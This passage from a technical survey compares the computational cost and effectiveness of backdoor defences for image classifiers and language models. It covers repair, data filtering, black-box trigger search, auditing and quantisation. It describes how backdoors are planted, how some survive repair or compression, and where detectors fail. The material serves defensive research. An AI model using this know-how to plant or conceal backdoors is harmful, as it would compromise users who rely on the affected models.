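The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scale. The twin's accuracy fell by 0.13 percentage points after fine-tuning, 2.49 after ANP and 5.70 after I-BAU. A company that ran I-BAU on every model it downloaded would lose that much accuracy even if none of them had a backdoor.

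ANP's figure also understates the accuracy loss. The benchmark chose the threshold for removing neurons using the attack success rate on test data, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that ignored attack success, the accuracy loss rose to 6.44 points. Unlearning has a similar problem. Neural Cleanse normally repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, but forcing the repair on a matching model without a backdoor lowered accuracy by 3.40 points.

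Some published repairs seem to raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to the settings of BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences. For three of its 16 attacks, training ended after 100 epochs, just when the learning rate was due to drop for the first time. The backdoored models were therefore not fully trained, and fine-tuning completed their training. WaNet was one of the three attacks. When otherwise identical models without backdoors were trained on its schedule, repairs raised their accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

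How well fine-tuning removes backdoors varies just as much. With BackdoorBench's software, it removed a simple patch backdoor from all 11 CIFAR-10 models and left an average attack success rate of 1.5%. In the researchers' own set-up, which had a slightly different network and half the share of poisoned images, it removed the backdoor from only one of eight models and left an average attack success rate of 37%. The first result alone would suggest that 0.5% to 5% of the training computation is enough to remove a backdoor.

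### Training safely on suspect data

A defender who controls the training can try to stop the model from learning the backdoor in the first place. Anti-backdoor learning uses the fact that models often learn poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones, because the trigger is such a reliable clue to the label. After the first few epochs, the program sets aside the examples with the lowest loss. It continues training on the rest and finally reverses the usual training step for the isolated examples, minimising

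average loss on the remaining examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the labels of the isolated examples, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class. Unlearning 500 isolated images for 20 epochs adds 30,000 forward-pass equivalents, or 0.2% of the training run.

Anti-backdoor learning is risky because it isolates and unlearns some examples whether or not the data contain poison. Xu and colleagues found that it ruined 41 of 50 backdoor-free counterparts of backdoored models. This is most likely because, without poisoned examples, the ones a model learns fastest are typical members of their classes, and unlearning those destroys knowledge the model needs.

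The decoupled scheme separates learning what images look like from learning their labels, and has three stages:

- In the self-supervised stage, the network sees no labels. It learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image, so a false label can't teach it to connect a trigger with the target class.
- The program then freezes these features and trains a small classifier on them with the labels. Poisoned images tend to have a high loss here, because their features don't match their labels.
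- In the semi-supervised stage, the program removes the labels of the suspicious examples and trains the whole network on the mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list the slowdown as 3 to 12 times. If the extra time reflects extra computation, a CIFAR-10 run would take 45 to 180 million forward-pass equivalents. The first stage can account for most of this. For example, training on two copies of 50,000 images for 500 epochs would take 150 million equivalents, ten times as many as the ordinary run. The defender doesn't need a separate clean dataset but has to repeat the process for each new model.

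Developers often fine-tune a language model by training small added parts while its other weights stay fixed, which makes another defense possible. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report, describes a method that adds several such parts and steers any backdoor in the training data into one of them. The developer then switches that part off before deploying the model. In most tests across four model families, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. The method has to be in place during fine-tuning, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

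### Cleaning the data once

Data filtering removes the poisoned examples and then uses ordinary training. But a poisoned image may look normal, and its effect appears only in a model that has learned from it. Most filters therefore train a model on the suspect data, use it to find the poisoned examples, and then train a second model on the rest.

Spectral Signatures, one of the older filters, does this with the features *f*(*x*) that the first model computes for each training image. For every class, the program subtracts the average features and finds the direction *v* in which the differences vary most. The score of an image is

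score = ((*f*(*x*) − class average) · *v*)²

If a class contains both genuine images and mislabelled ones with a trigger, the two groups usually lie far apart along *v*. The program removes the images with the highest scores. Computing the features takes 50,000 forward passes, which is negligible compared with two training runs.

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, found that filters like this fail when the poisoned images have correct labels. An attacker can achieve that by choosing images that already belong to the target class and altering them almost invisibly. UltraClean makes two copies of each training image and removes fine noise from each with a different standard filter. If *v*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the model's output probabilities for the original and the two copies, the score is

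*s* = ‖*v* − *v*₁‖ + ‖*v* − *v*₂‖

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Removing noise barely affects the prediction for an ordinary image, but it can destroy a trigger and so change the output a great deal. The program removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

At CIFAR-10 scale, training the first model takes 15 million forward-pass equivalents and scoring the images takes 3 × 50,000 = 150,000. If the filter removes 30% of the images, as it did in Zhao and Lao's main tests, training the second model takes 10.5 million. The total of 25.7 million is 1.7 times the computation of an ordinary training run.

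Zhao and Lao argue that filtering saves more computation when a dataset serves several models. The decoupled scheme protects one model but doesn't identify the poisoned examples, so the owner has to repeat it for each model. For ten models, UltraClean would take 15.2 million equivalents to filter the dataset once and 10.5 million to train each model, or about 120 million in all. Ten runs of the decoupled scheme would take between 450 million and 1.8 billion. UltraClean would also take less computation than ten ordinary runs, which take 150 million, because the filtered dataset is smaller.

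Filtering out poisoned data also removes clean data. UltraClean detected 97.78% of the poisoned examples on average in the tests on mislabelled images. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, removing 15,000 images at that detection rate would catch 4,889 of them and discard about 10,100 clean ones, more than a fifth of the clean data. It would leave 111 poisoned images. Zhao and Lao write that any model trained on the cleaned dataset will be free of backdoors, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's simplest test backdoor needed only three images. That backdoor had an unusually large trigger, so 111 images may well be too few for a subtler attack to work, but this isn't guaranteed.

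### Computation or clean data

For small image classifiers, preparing clean data usually takes longer than the computation. Gao and colleagues used a GPU to run ten copies of an image through a small CIFAR-10 network in about 6 milliseconds. At that speed, a repair equivalent to 75,000 forward passes takes 45 seconds. If a person needs ten seconds to check and label an image, preparing the 2,500 images takes about seven hours. Reese and colleagues note that ordinary photographs are relatively easy to collect, whereas medical images can be expensive and hard to obtain.

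A shortage of clean data also makes repairs more harmful. When Xu and colleagues fine-pruned a model that had no backdoor, its accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defender with the whole dataset could instead train from scratch, at least for a network of this size, but a defender with little data has fewer alternatives.

Some recent methods reduce the need for suitable data. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that hiding the parts of an image that most influence a model often stops the trigger from working. Three test models kept about 90% of their ordinary performance with 45% of the image tokens hidden. The defender uses this technique to prepare training examples and then fine-tunes the model on them, without any outside dataset or auxiliary model.

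*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes another method, OrthoPurify, which compares the suspect model with an approximately clean one that the defender builds. Its developers tested it with data that differed from the attacker's training data, which is more realistic than the conditions in most repair tests. In a separate test on an ImageNet classifier, it lowered the attack success rate from 95.3% to 0% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

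### Repairing language models

Training a large language model again is out of reach for almost everyone who downloads one. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, a model with 7 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens takes

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 6.7 years to train the model. The same GPU would need 52 seconds to fine-tune it for five epochs on 200 texts of 500 tokens each.

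A short fine-tuning run on clean data may not weaken a backdoor at all. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) fine-tuned backdoored LLaMA-2 models on 200 clean examples. For a backdoor that makes a 7-billion-parameter model refuse requests, the average attack success rate was 82.0% before fine-tuning and 82.7% after.

Li and Kim first investigated where the backdoor was stored by undoing the changes that poisoned training had made to different parts of the model. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes to the attention layers, but not when they undid those to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the dense layers between them. The backdoor was also stored redundantly. They had to undo the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP blocks to eliminate it, so cutting out one or two suspicious layers would not have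 helped.

Their repair therefore looks for the parts of the MLPs that backdoors in general tend to use. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. One member of each pair learns a new backdoor that the defender has chosen, and the other trains only on the same clean texts. If Δ*i,j* is the difference between the two members of pair *i* in channel *j*, a small unit of the MLP, the channel's score is

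*s**j* = average over *i* of ‖Δ*i,j*‖ + λ × average over pairs *i* and *k* of max(0, cos(Δ*i,j*, Δ*k,j*))

The first term is high if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Both members of a pair start from the suspect model, so the original backdoor largely cancels out and the defender needs no clean reference. The program resets the highest-scoring channels and then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples for five epochs.

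The table shows the attack success rate averaged over five attacks when the defender can change all the weights. CROW is an earlier repair method that trains a model to keep its internal signals consistent from one layer to the next.

| Model and hidden behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, biased sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
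| 13 billion, biased sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 45.6% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion, refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

The method was the most effective in every row, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in the last one. Using more pairs might not change this, because the benefit levelled off after five pairs in the three cases that Li and Kim examined. The settings also differ between models. Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, and for another model, Mistral, they also had to suppress some attention heads. A defender with an unfamiliar model would have to find suitable settings without knowing the real attack success rate.

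Training the 12 extra models takes most of the computation. Suppose each model trains for five epochs, the clean member of each pair on 200 texts and the backdoored member on those texts plus a poisoned copy of each. Training the pairs then takes 18 times as much computation as the final fine-tuning, and the whole repair takes about 17 minutes on the GPU described above. Storing 12 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes 168 GB, though the defender can process one pair at a time.

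*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies the same idea by fine-tuning the suspect model twice instead of training 12 extra models. The defender first plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the attacker's backdoor relies on similar internal mechanisms, the second round of training weakens it too. The mechanisms were similar for backdoors with the same task, so the defender has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

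*Lethe* (2025) dilutes the backdoor, without searching for it, by merging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model that the defender trains on less than 10% of the training samples. For a fine-tuning dataset this is a small amount of data, but the same share of a language model's pretraining text would be very large.

A defender who has already recovered the trigger can remove the backdoor very effectively. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a repair that trains the model on its own answers to 512 ordinary prompts, without labels or a clean reference model. After 600 training steps, the average attack success rate had fallen from 95% to 1%, and the average quality score had barely changed. As with image classifiers, the total computation depends on the trigger search.

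Many people download only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a public model. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and changing less than 1% of a model's parameters in this way can plant a backdoor. Adapters are quick to repair because they are small. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of an adapter's weights with those of the base model and realigns the ones that poisoning has distorted. This took less than 20 seconds for every model tested, but it requires a base model that the defender trusts.

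Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested an even faster repair, which finds the direction in which a trigger shifts the signals in each part of the adapter and removes that direction from the weights. The repair took less than five seconds and lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 0% on a test set of 1,000 examples. However, in all 168 parts of the adapter, gradients could still reach the suppressed direction. Further training can therefore restore the backdoor, and the researchers saw backdoors return after one epoch. A user who fine-tunes a repaired adapter on new data would have to repair it again, even though ordinary use would show no sign that the backdoor had returned.

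Repair can also reduce a language model's general ability. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CROW was more likely to do this than CleanGen, which leaves the weights unchanged and checks the model's output against a second language model. But CleanGen keeps both models in memory and doubles the computation for as long as the model is in use. In Li and Kim's tests, the attack lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.0% to 13.6%, and repair raised it only to 17.6%, although the repaired model held better conversations than the backdoored one.

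### TrojAI's results and the price of certainty

TrojAI scored repairs with a single number, fidelity, which rewards a method for stopping attacks and penalises it for lowering accuracy:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85.5% scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score. For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on a broad test of knowledge.

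The following results are from the 2024 round on image classifiers. PSMA, a method from the research institute SRI, does not change the network's weights. It compares the network's internal values for each input with those for 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the values.

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
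|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Simple pruning left almost a quarter of the attacks working and did the most damage to models without backdoors. PSMA did much better, although Reese and colleagues give its best score as 0.94 elsewhere. It was trained on 288 networks supplied by the organisers, half of them backdoored. A defender without such a collection would have to train its own, which would take 4.3 billion forward-pass equivalents at the scale of the CIFAR-10 run.

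Tele-LoRA, the same team's repair method for language models, does even more of its computation during set-up. A small network with about 30,000 parameters takes the suspect model's internal values on clean sentences as input and predicts an adapter that should suppress the backdoor. The defender needs only forward passes on the suspect model, which take much less memory than fine-tuning, but someone must first train the small network on known backdoored models.

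After six years of work, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can lower the risk, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The attack success rates in this section come from researchers who planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, and so can't tell whether a repair has worked or whether a longer one would do better. Planting a test backdoor and checking that the repair removes it gives some evidence, but the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.

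Repair therefore lowers the risk, but the defender may still need other protection. For a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, a minute of fine-tuning may be the only protection worth running. Where a single successful attack would be disastrous, a defender with trusted data has good reason to train from scratch, even though this takes 200 times as much computation as the short CIFAR-10 repair.

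Reese and colleagues recommend combining repair with a filter that rejects suspicious inputs. The filter soon uses more computation than the repair. If a defender repairs a CIFAR-10 model with 75,000 forward-pass equivalents and then runs STRIP with ten copies of each input, the filter will have used as much computation as the repair after 7,500 inputs.

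## Why machine learning as a service makes defence harder to afford

A customer who rents predictions can't repair the model and pays for every extra forward pass that a filter makes. Researchers often cite this customer to explain why backdoors threaten machine learning as a service. The argument has three premises:

- Customers rent models because they lack the computation, data or expertise to build their own.
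- Most defences need weights or gradients, clean data and a lot of computation.
- The provider has all of these, but may be careless or may be the attacker.

If all three premises are true, the people with the strongest motive to check a model lack the means to do it. Each premise is true of only some customers, defences and providers.

### What customers lack

Li and colleagues, who designed BDFirewall for rented models, write that many individuals and smaller companies can't afford to run large models on their own machines. Other customers could afford it but rent because the owner sells only predictions. Such a company might have plenty of GPUs and still be unable to run Neural Cleanse, because it doesn't have the weights. Lack of access is therefore a bigger obstacle than lack of computation for customers who rent predictions.

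Only some defences need a lot of computation. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on 2,500 images take 0.5% of the computation of a CIFAR-10 training run, and TRODO scanned most of the TrojAI image classifiers in about two minutes each. What customers can run depends mainly on what they rent, and those who receive the weights can usually run defences like these.

| Rented service | What the customer has | Defences open to the customer | Defences that need the provider or an auditor |
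|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights and a clean dataset | All families, within the customer's budget | None |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Outputs and the fine-tuning data | Data filtering, input filters, black-box detection | Gradient-based trigger inversion, weight inspection, pruning |
| Predictions | Outputs | Input filters that need no gradients, black-box detection | All of the above, plus any retraining |

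Customers who rent fine-tuning can filter their examples before uploading them. If they know the trigger, they can also perform the unlearning repair by adding examples that contain the trigger and have correct answers. If they don't know it, they can only fine-tune on clean examples, which did not remove the backdoor in Li and Kim's tests on language models.

*aiXamine* (2025), which describes a testing service that uses only inputs and outputs, calls current black-box detection methods for language models ineffective. Without internal activations or a known clean model for comparison, a defender can't reliably tell the effect of a trigger from ordinary variation in language. BAIT is a partial exception, but it works only with interfaces that reveal token probabilities.

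### Paying for a filter by the query

A filter that sends 100 altered copies with each input multiplies the bill for predictions by 101. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images, a customer who sends a million images a month would pay $101,000 instead of $1,000.

| Use of the filter | Predictions per month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 million | $1,000 |
| 10 copies of every image | 11 million | $11,000 |
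| 100 copies of every image | 101 million | $101,000 |
| 100 copies of 1% of the images | 2 million | $2,000 |

The option in the last row could suit a bank that checks only the photographs used to approve large payments, but it doesn't help a customer who can't tell in advance which inputs matter.

Li and colleagues rule out extra queries in BDFirewall because these would use more computation and cost the user money. The customer purifies each image before sending it, so the provider charges the same amount. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for batches of 128, purifying a million images would take about 1.8 hours on a GPU, which is likely to cost far less than 100 million extra predictions. But the customer then needs a GPU, several trained networks and a small clean dataset that resembles the task. Customers who rent a model because they lack these things would have to acquire them.

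A complete ban on queries also rules out filters that make only a few. The first stage of Lite-BD needs one extra prediction per image, which would double the bill. But clean images then go on to a second stage that needs more predictions.

### Searching for a trigger without gradients

Checking the whole model once avoids a charge on every input, but searching for a trigger through an interface takes far more queries than the gradient steps it would need with the weights. A defender with the weights can compute the gradient for every input value in one backward pass. Without them, the defender could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and querying the model after each change. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each gradient would take 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. For a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, it would take more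 than 150,000.

Even this works only if the interface returns probabilities. If it returns only a label, a tiny change to one pixel will almost never have a visible effect. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, developed a detector for such interfaces. It estimates a gradient by adding random patterns to the whole image:

estimated gradient = average over *i* of *S*(*x* + δ·*u**i*) × *u**i*

Here *uᵢ* is a random pattern and δ is a small number. *S* is 1 if the model assigns the altered image to the target class and −1 if it doesn't, so the average points roughly towards the target class. AEVA uses 200 patterns, and so 200 queries, for each estimate. Computing an exact gradient takes the equivalent of two or three forward passes.

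The estimate is useful only close to the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the label. Farther away, all 200 altered images receive the same label, so the average does not indicate the direction of the target class. AEVA therefore blends each image with a real image of the target class and uses more queries to find the blend at which the label switches.

Reconstructing a single trigger this way would require many triggered images to be close to the boundary at once, which is hard to arrange. AEVA instead finds a separate alteration for each image. In a backdoored model, these alterations tend to concentrate on the pixels the trigger would cover, which produces a sharp peak. One peak is weak evidence, because in one experiment 47% of the peaks for target classes were within the range for ordinary classes. But if the peaks are independent, the chance that six of them are all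 within that range is 0.47⁶, about 1%. AEVA combines the highest peaks for each class and looks for an outlier, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes.

Guo and colleagues report that AEVA correctly classified 91.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 95.4% of clean ones. For a simple patch trigger, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.98 for Neural Cleanse, which had access to the weights. Detection without the weights was therefore only slightly less accurate in this test, but it took many more queries. With 40 images for each of ten classes, AEVA examines 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 combinations of image and target class. Estimating the gradient once for every combination takes 720,000 queries in total, and the search repeats the estimate as it refines each alteration. With 200 classes, one estimate per combination would take 318 million queries.

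*DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a search that needs the probability of each class but no gradients. For each clean image, it takes the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. If *d* is this difference for a triggered image, the score of a candidate trigger is

score = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ*d*))

The score is a smoothed version of the attack success rate that also rises when a trigger almost works. The program uses a procedure called simulated annealing. It changes the candidate trigger at random and keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, more often at first than later, which helps it leave dead ends.

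With 10,000 steps and 32 images, the search takes 320,000 queries per class if the program stores the current candidate's score. For a small patch on a CIFAR-10 model, it took 66 seconds per class on a V100 GPU, or 11 minutes for all ten classes. At $1 per 1,000 queries, searching all ten classes would cost a customer $3,200. If the interface accepted only ten queries a second, this would take 3.7 days.

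The next table gives query counts for ten-class models at the same assumed price. It includes MNTD, the detector that learns from reference models, for comparison.

| Method | Output it needs | Queries | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Probabilities | 10 | $0.01 |
| DeBackdoor, 1,000 steps | Probabilities | 320,000 | $320 |
| DeBackdoor, 10,000 steps | Probabilities | 3.2 million | $3,200 |
| AEVA, one estimate per combination | Labels | At least 720,000 | $720 |
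| AEVA, ten estimates per combination | Labels | At least 7.2 million | $7,200 |

MNTD needs few queries because its developers trained up to 4,096 reference models for each task. A customer with little computation can't train that many, but an auditor who checks many models for the same task could.

On models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, DeBackdoor separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly in every group except handwritten digits with patch triggers, where the AUROC was 0.9. Some of these patches were large enough to change the digit itself, so they also worked on clean models. Detection was much less accurate with a less smooth score, closer to a plain count of successes, which suggests that the search would work poorly through an interface that returns only labels.

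DeBackdoor also needs a template for each type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. A defender who doesn't know the type has to repeat the search with each template. *DeBackdoor* compares this reliance on templates to antivirus software, which can miss an attack that isn't on its list. The 1,000-step version is enough for warps and faint noise, so some templates add fewer queries than others.

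### The smallest possible number of queries

Better algorithms might reduce these query counts. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated the minimum number of queries any method would need in an idealised case, however much it computed between queries. In this case, the defender has a list of *H* possible models, each with a different working trigger, and has to find the trigger for the model behind the interface. Each query tests one candidate trigger and returns a label.

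Hwang and Seok constructed two lists, FAST and SLOW. The triggers are equally effective in both, and for each candidate the two lists contain the same number of models that return each label. The only difference is which models return which wrong label. In FAST, wrong labels can halve the main group of possibilities with each query, like good questions in a guessing game. In SLOW, a wrong label may rule out only one model in the hardest group. For lists of at least 12 models, the smallest numbers of queries that guarantee success are

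FAST: log₂(2*H*/3)  SLOW: *H*/3 − 1  hit or miss only: *H* − 1

The last formula applies to both lists if the interface reveals only whether the model returned the target class. Every failed test then rules out just one model.

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Hit or miss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 (from the formulas) | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

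For the first three sizes, Hwang and Seok trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for every model in each list. All 6,048 responses matched the theory. The attack success rate therefore doesn't determine how many queries a defender needs to find a trigger. Neither does the number of different labels an interface returns, since FAST and SLOW return the same labels.

A real customer has no list of possible models and usually doesn't know the target class, so the FAST figures are far too optimistic for an ordinary search. Hwang and Seok also analyse a simpler method that samples candidate triggers at random and tests each on several images. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work, η the smallest gap between any candidate's success rate and the required rate, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The following numbers are then sufficient:

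candidates = ln(2/δ) ÷ ρ

images per candidate = ln(4 × candidates ÷ δ) ÷ (2η²)

If η is 0.2, δ is 5% and one candidate in 10,000 works, the method tests 36,889 candidates on 187 images each, or 6.9 million queries in total. If only one in a million works, it needs more than 100 times as many queries. A search that learns from earlier answers may need far fewer, but the customer can't know in advance whether it will.

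*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) also measures how hard rare triggers are to detect by the number of queries an auditor needs. It distinguishes auditors who see only a random sample of inputs from those who choose each query based on earlier answers and those who can look inside the model. Random sampling is especially inefficient. If one input in a million carries the trigger, an auditor needs about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and must then recognise that the model's answer to it was wrong.

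### What a provider or an auditor can do

A provider has the model's weights and can run one scan for many customers. The slow version of CSO, which recovers trigger phrases from language models, took 1,400 minutes for a small classifier. If 10,000 customers use the same model, that is 8.4 seconds of GPU time per customer. If every customer were able to run the scan and did so separately, they would use almost 27 years of GPU time in total. Customers with their own fine-tuned versions don't get this saving, since each version needs its own check.

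An honest provider has good reason to run the scan but may still lose control of its models. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in an SAP platform that exposed customers' private AI files. The researchers also got into public and private models on Hugging Face without authorisation. Attackers with this kind of access could alter a model after its owner had scanned it. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by asking the provider to delete training data that looks harmless. A provider would therefore need to scan a model again after each update and check between updates that the stored weights haven't changed.

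A dishonest provider could simply lie about the result. An outside auditor could give customers better evidence, provided that the provider lets the auditor examine the weights. TrojAI's test harness is a working example of how to do this with little human involvement:

- A research team shares its packaged detector with NIST online as a single container file.
- About every ten minutes, NIST's control program checks for new files. It starts every connection itself, because NIST's rules forbid incoming ones.
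- The program copies the container to an isolated virtual machine and disables the internet connection while the detector runs.
- When the run ends, the program saves the results, releases the virtual machine and updates a public table of scores. Only the team that submitted the detector receives the detailed logs.

The original machine had six V100 GPUs, each with 32 GB of memory. Two virtual machines handled short trial runs, which helped teams find software errors, and four ran the full tests. Each container had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so it would remain useful after the competition.

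NIST built the harness to protect its test models and computers from untrusted detectors. An auditor could use the same separation to keep a provider's weights from a detector's developers, and give customers only the result. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body for models in critical systems. At BAIT's average of 794 seconds per model, one virtual machine could check about 109 language models a day if its GPU were as fast as the hardware in that test. But a 32 GB GPU can hold at most 16 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so an auditor would need far larger machines for the biggest commercial models.

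The customer also needs to know that the provider serves the model the auditor examined. An auditor could publish the exact probabilities that the approved model gives for some fixed inputs, and customers could compare them with the answers they receive. This would catch a careless substitution, but it would also flag honest changes, most commonly compression.

### When the served model is a compressed copy

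Companies often compress a model before putting it into service, so that it needs less memory and answers faster. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. If *w* is the original weight and *b* the number of bits, a simple version is

stored weight = *s* × round(*w* ÷ *s*), where *s* = (largest absolute weight) ÷ (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.5. In the 8-bit format, INT8, the steps are about 0.004 wide, so a weight of 0.03 rounds to 0.031. In the 4-bit format, INT4, the steps are 0.071 wide, so the same weight rounds to 0.

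Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether defences still work after this rounding. They planted a backdoor in two image classifiers, with a 3 × 3 white square as the trigger, and ran five defences on each classifier at three levels of precision. Only Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor in any of these tests.

| Model | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
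|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| CIFAR-10 | INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| Traffic signs | INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

Pandey and Ye show clearly that the backdoors they tested survived INT8 quantisation. They also conclude that INT8 defeats all five defences, but this depends on Neural Cleanse missing the backdoors in two models. The other four defences (STRIP, activation clustering, spectral signatures and a detector based on fine-pruning) had already failed at full precision, so their failure on the compressed models is not evidence that quantisation defeated them.

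Rounding or a lack of software support could explain the two misses on compressed models. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the reconstructed trigger for the target class had a size of 216, compared with a median of 282. In the INT8 model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which leaves flat regions where gradients give little guidance. However, *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools don't directly support gradient computation for quantised models. The INT4 test only simulated 4-bit weights and still calculated in ordinary 32-bit numbers. Neural Cleanse detected the traffic-sign backdoor in that test despite the coarser rounding, which suggests that missing gradients could explain the INT8 failures better than lost precision.

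Detectors that use no gradients can fail for other reasons. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that MNTD missed a backdoor after INT8 compression. MNTD's classifier had learned from continuous outputs, but the compressed model produced whole numbers from −128 to 127. A defender could retrain MNTD on compressed reference models, but would have to repeat at least part of the set-up for each format.

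Pandey and Ye advise defenders to scan the full-precision model before compressing it. This is sensible for ordinary backdoors, but they also cite attacks that stay dormant until quantisation activates them. A scan of the full-precision model would miss these, so a careful defender has to scan the compressed model too. A provider that offers one model in three compressed formats would need four scans instead of one.

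Comparing a compressed model's weights with the originals takes only a few operations per weight, much less computation than another scan. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes an attack that manipulates the rounding itself, and suggests checking whether the differences between the two sets of weights exceed normal rounding noise. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step, so a larger change means the weight was rounded some other way. But some legitimate compression methods also round some weights to the farther step to preserve accuracy, and these would trigger false alarms. The check also requires both sets of weights, so a customer who rents predictions has to rely on the provider or an auditor to run it.

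## How the approaches compare in measured cost and in protection

Published running times give little help to a customer, provider or auditor who is checking a model and has to choose a defence. *SoK*, a November 2025 survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 5%, or roughly nine papers, reported running time. Each team also used its own hardware, which makes the times hard to compare.

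### Fifteen defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, using the default settings in each defence's published code. They tested five attacks and four types of network on three image datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about 1.5 hours each. A defender's average is likely to be higher, because this figure excludes Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and every run that timed out after 24 hours, which is 16 times the average.

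Incompatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within 10 hours. All three have results for CIFAR-100 but not for ImageNet, so dataset size was probably the obstacle. Abad and colleagues attribute this to extensive clustering and repeated gradient searches, which take much longer on large datasets. Other ImageNet runs timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory, over twice the amount available to each detector on TrojAI's test machines.

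For some defences, running time also depended on whether the model had a backdoor. Some were faster on clean models and others were slower, perhaps because the slower ones keep checking when they find nothing unusual. Spectral signatures took about as long either way. A repository that times a defence only on backdoored test models could misjudge how long it will take on ordinary uploads.

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. The first row, included for comparison, gives averages over all the poisoning rates tested. A dash means the defence produced no result.

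| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| BadExpert | Extracts the backdoor to recognise triggered inputs | 82% | 74% | 77% | 57% |
| Metasift | Picks a clean subset of the training data | 12% | 23% | 71% | 0.2% |
| CBD | Defended training | 60% | 46% | 33% | 28% |
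| SCALE-UP | Input filter | 63% | 62% | 20% | 85% |
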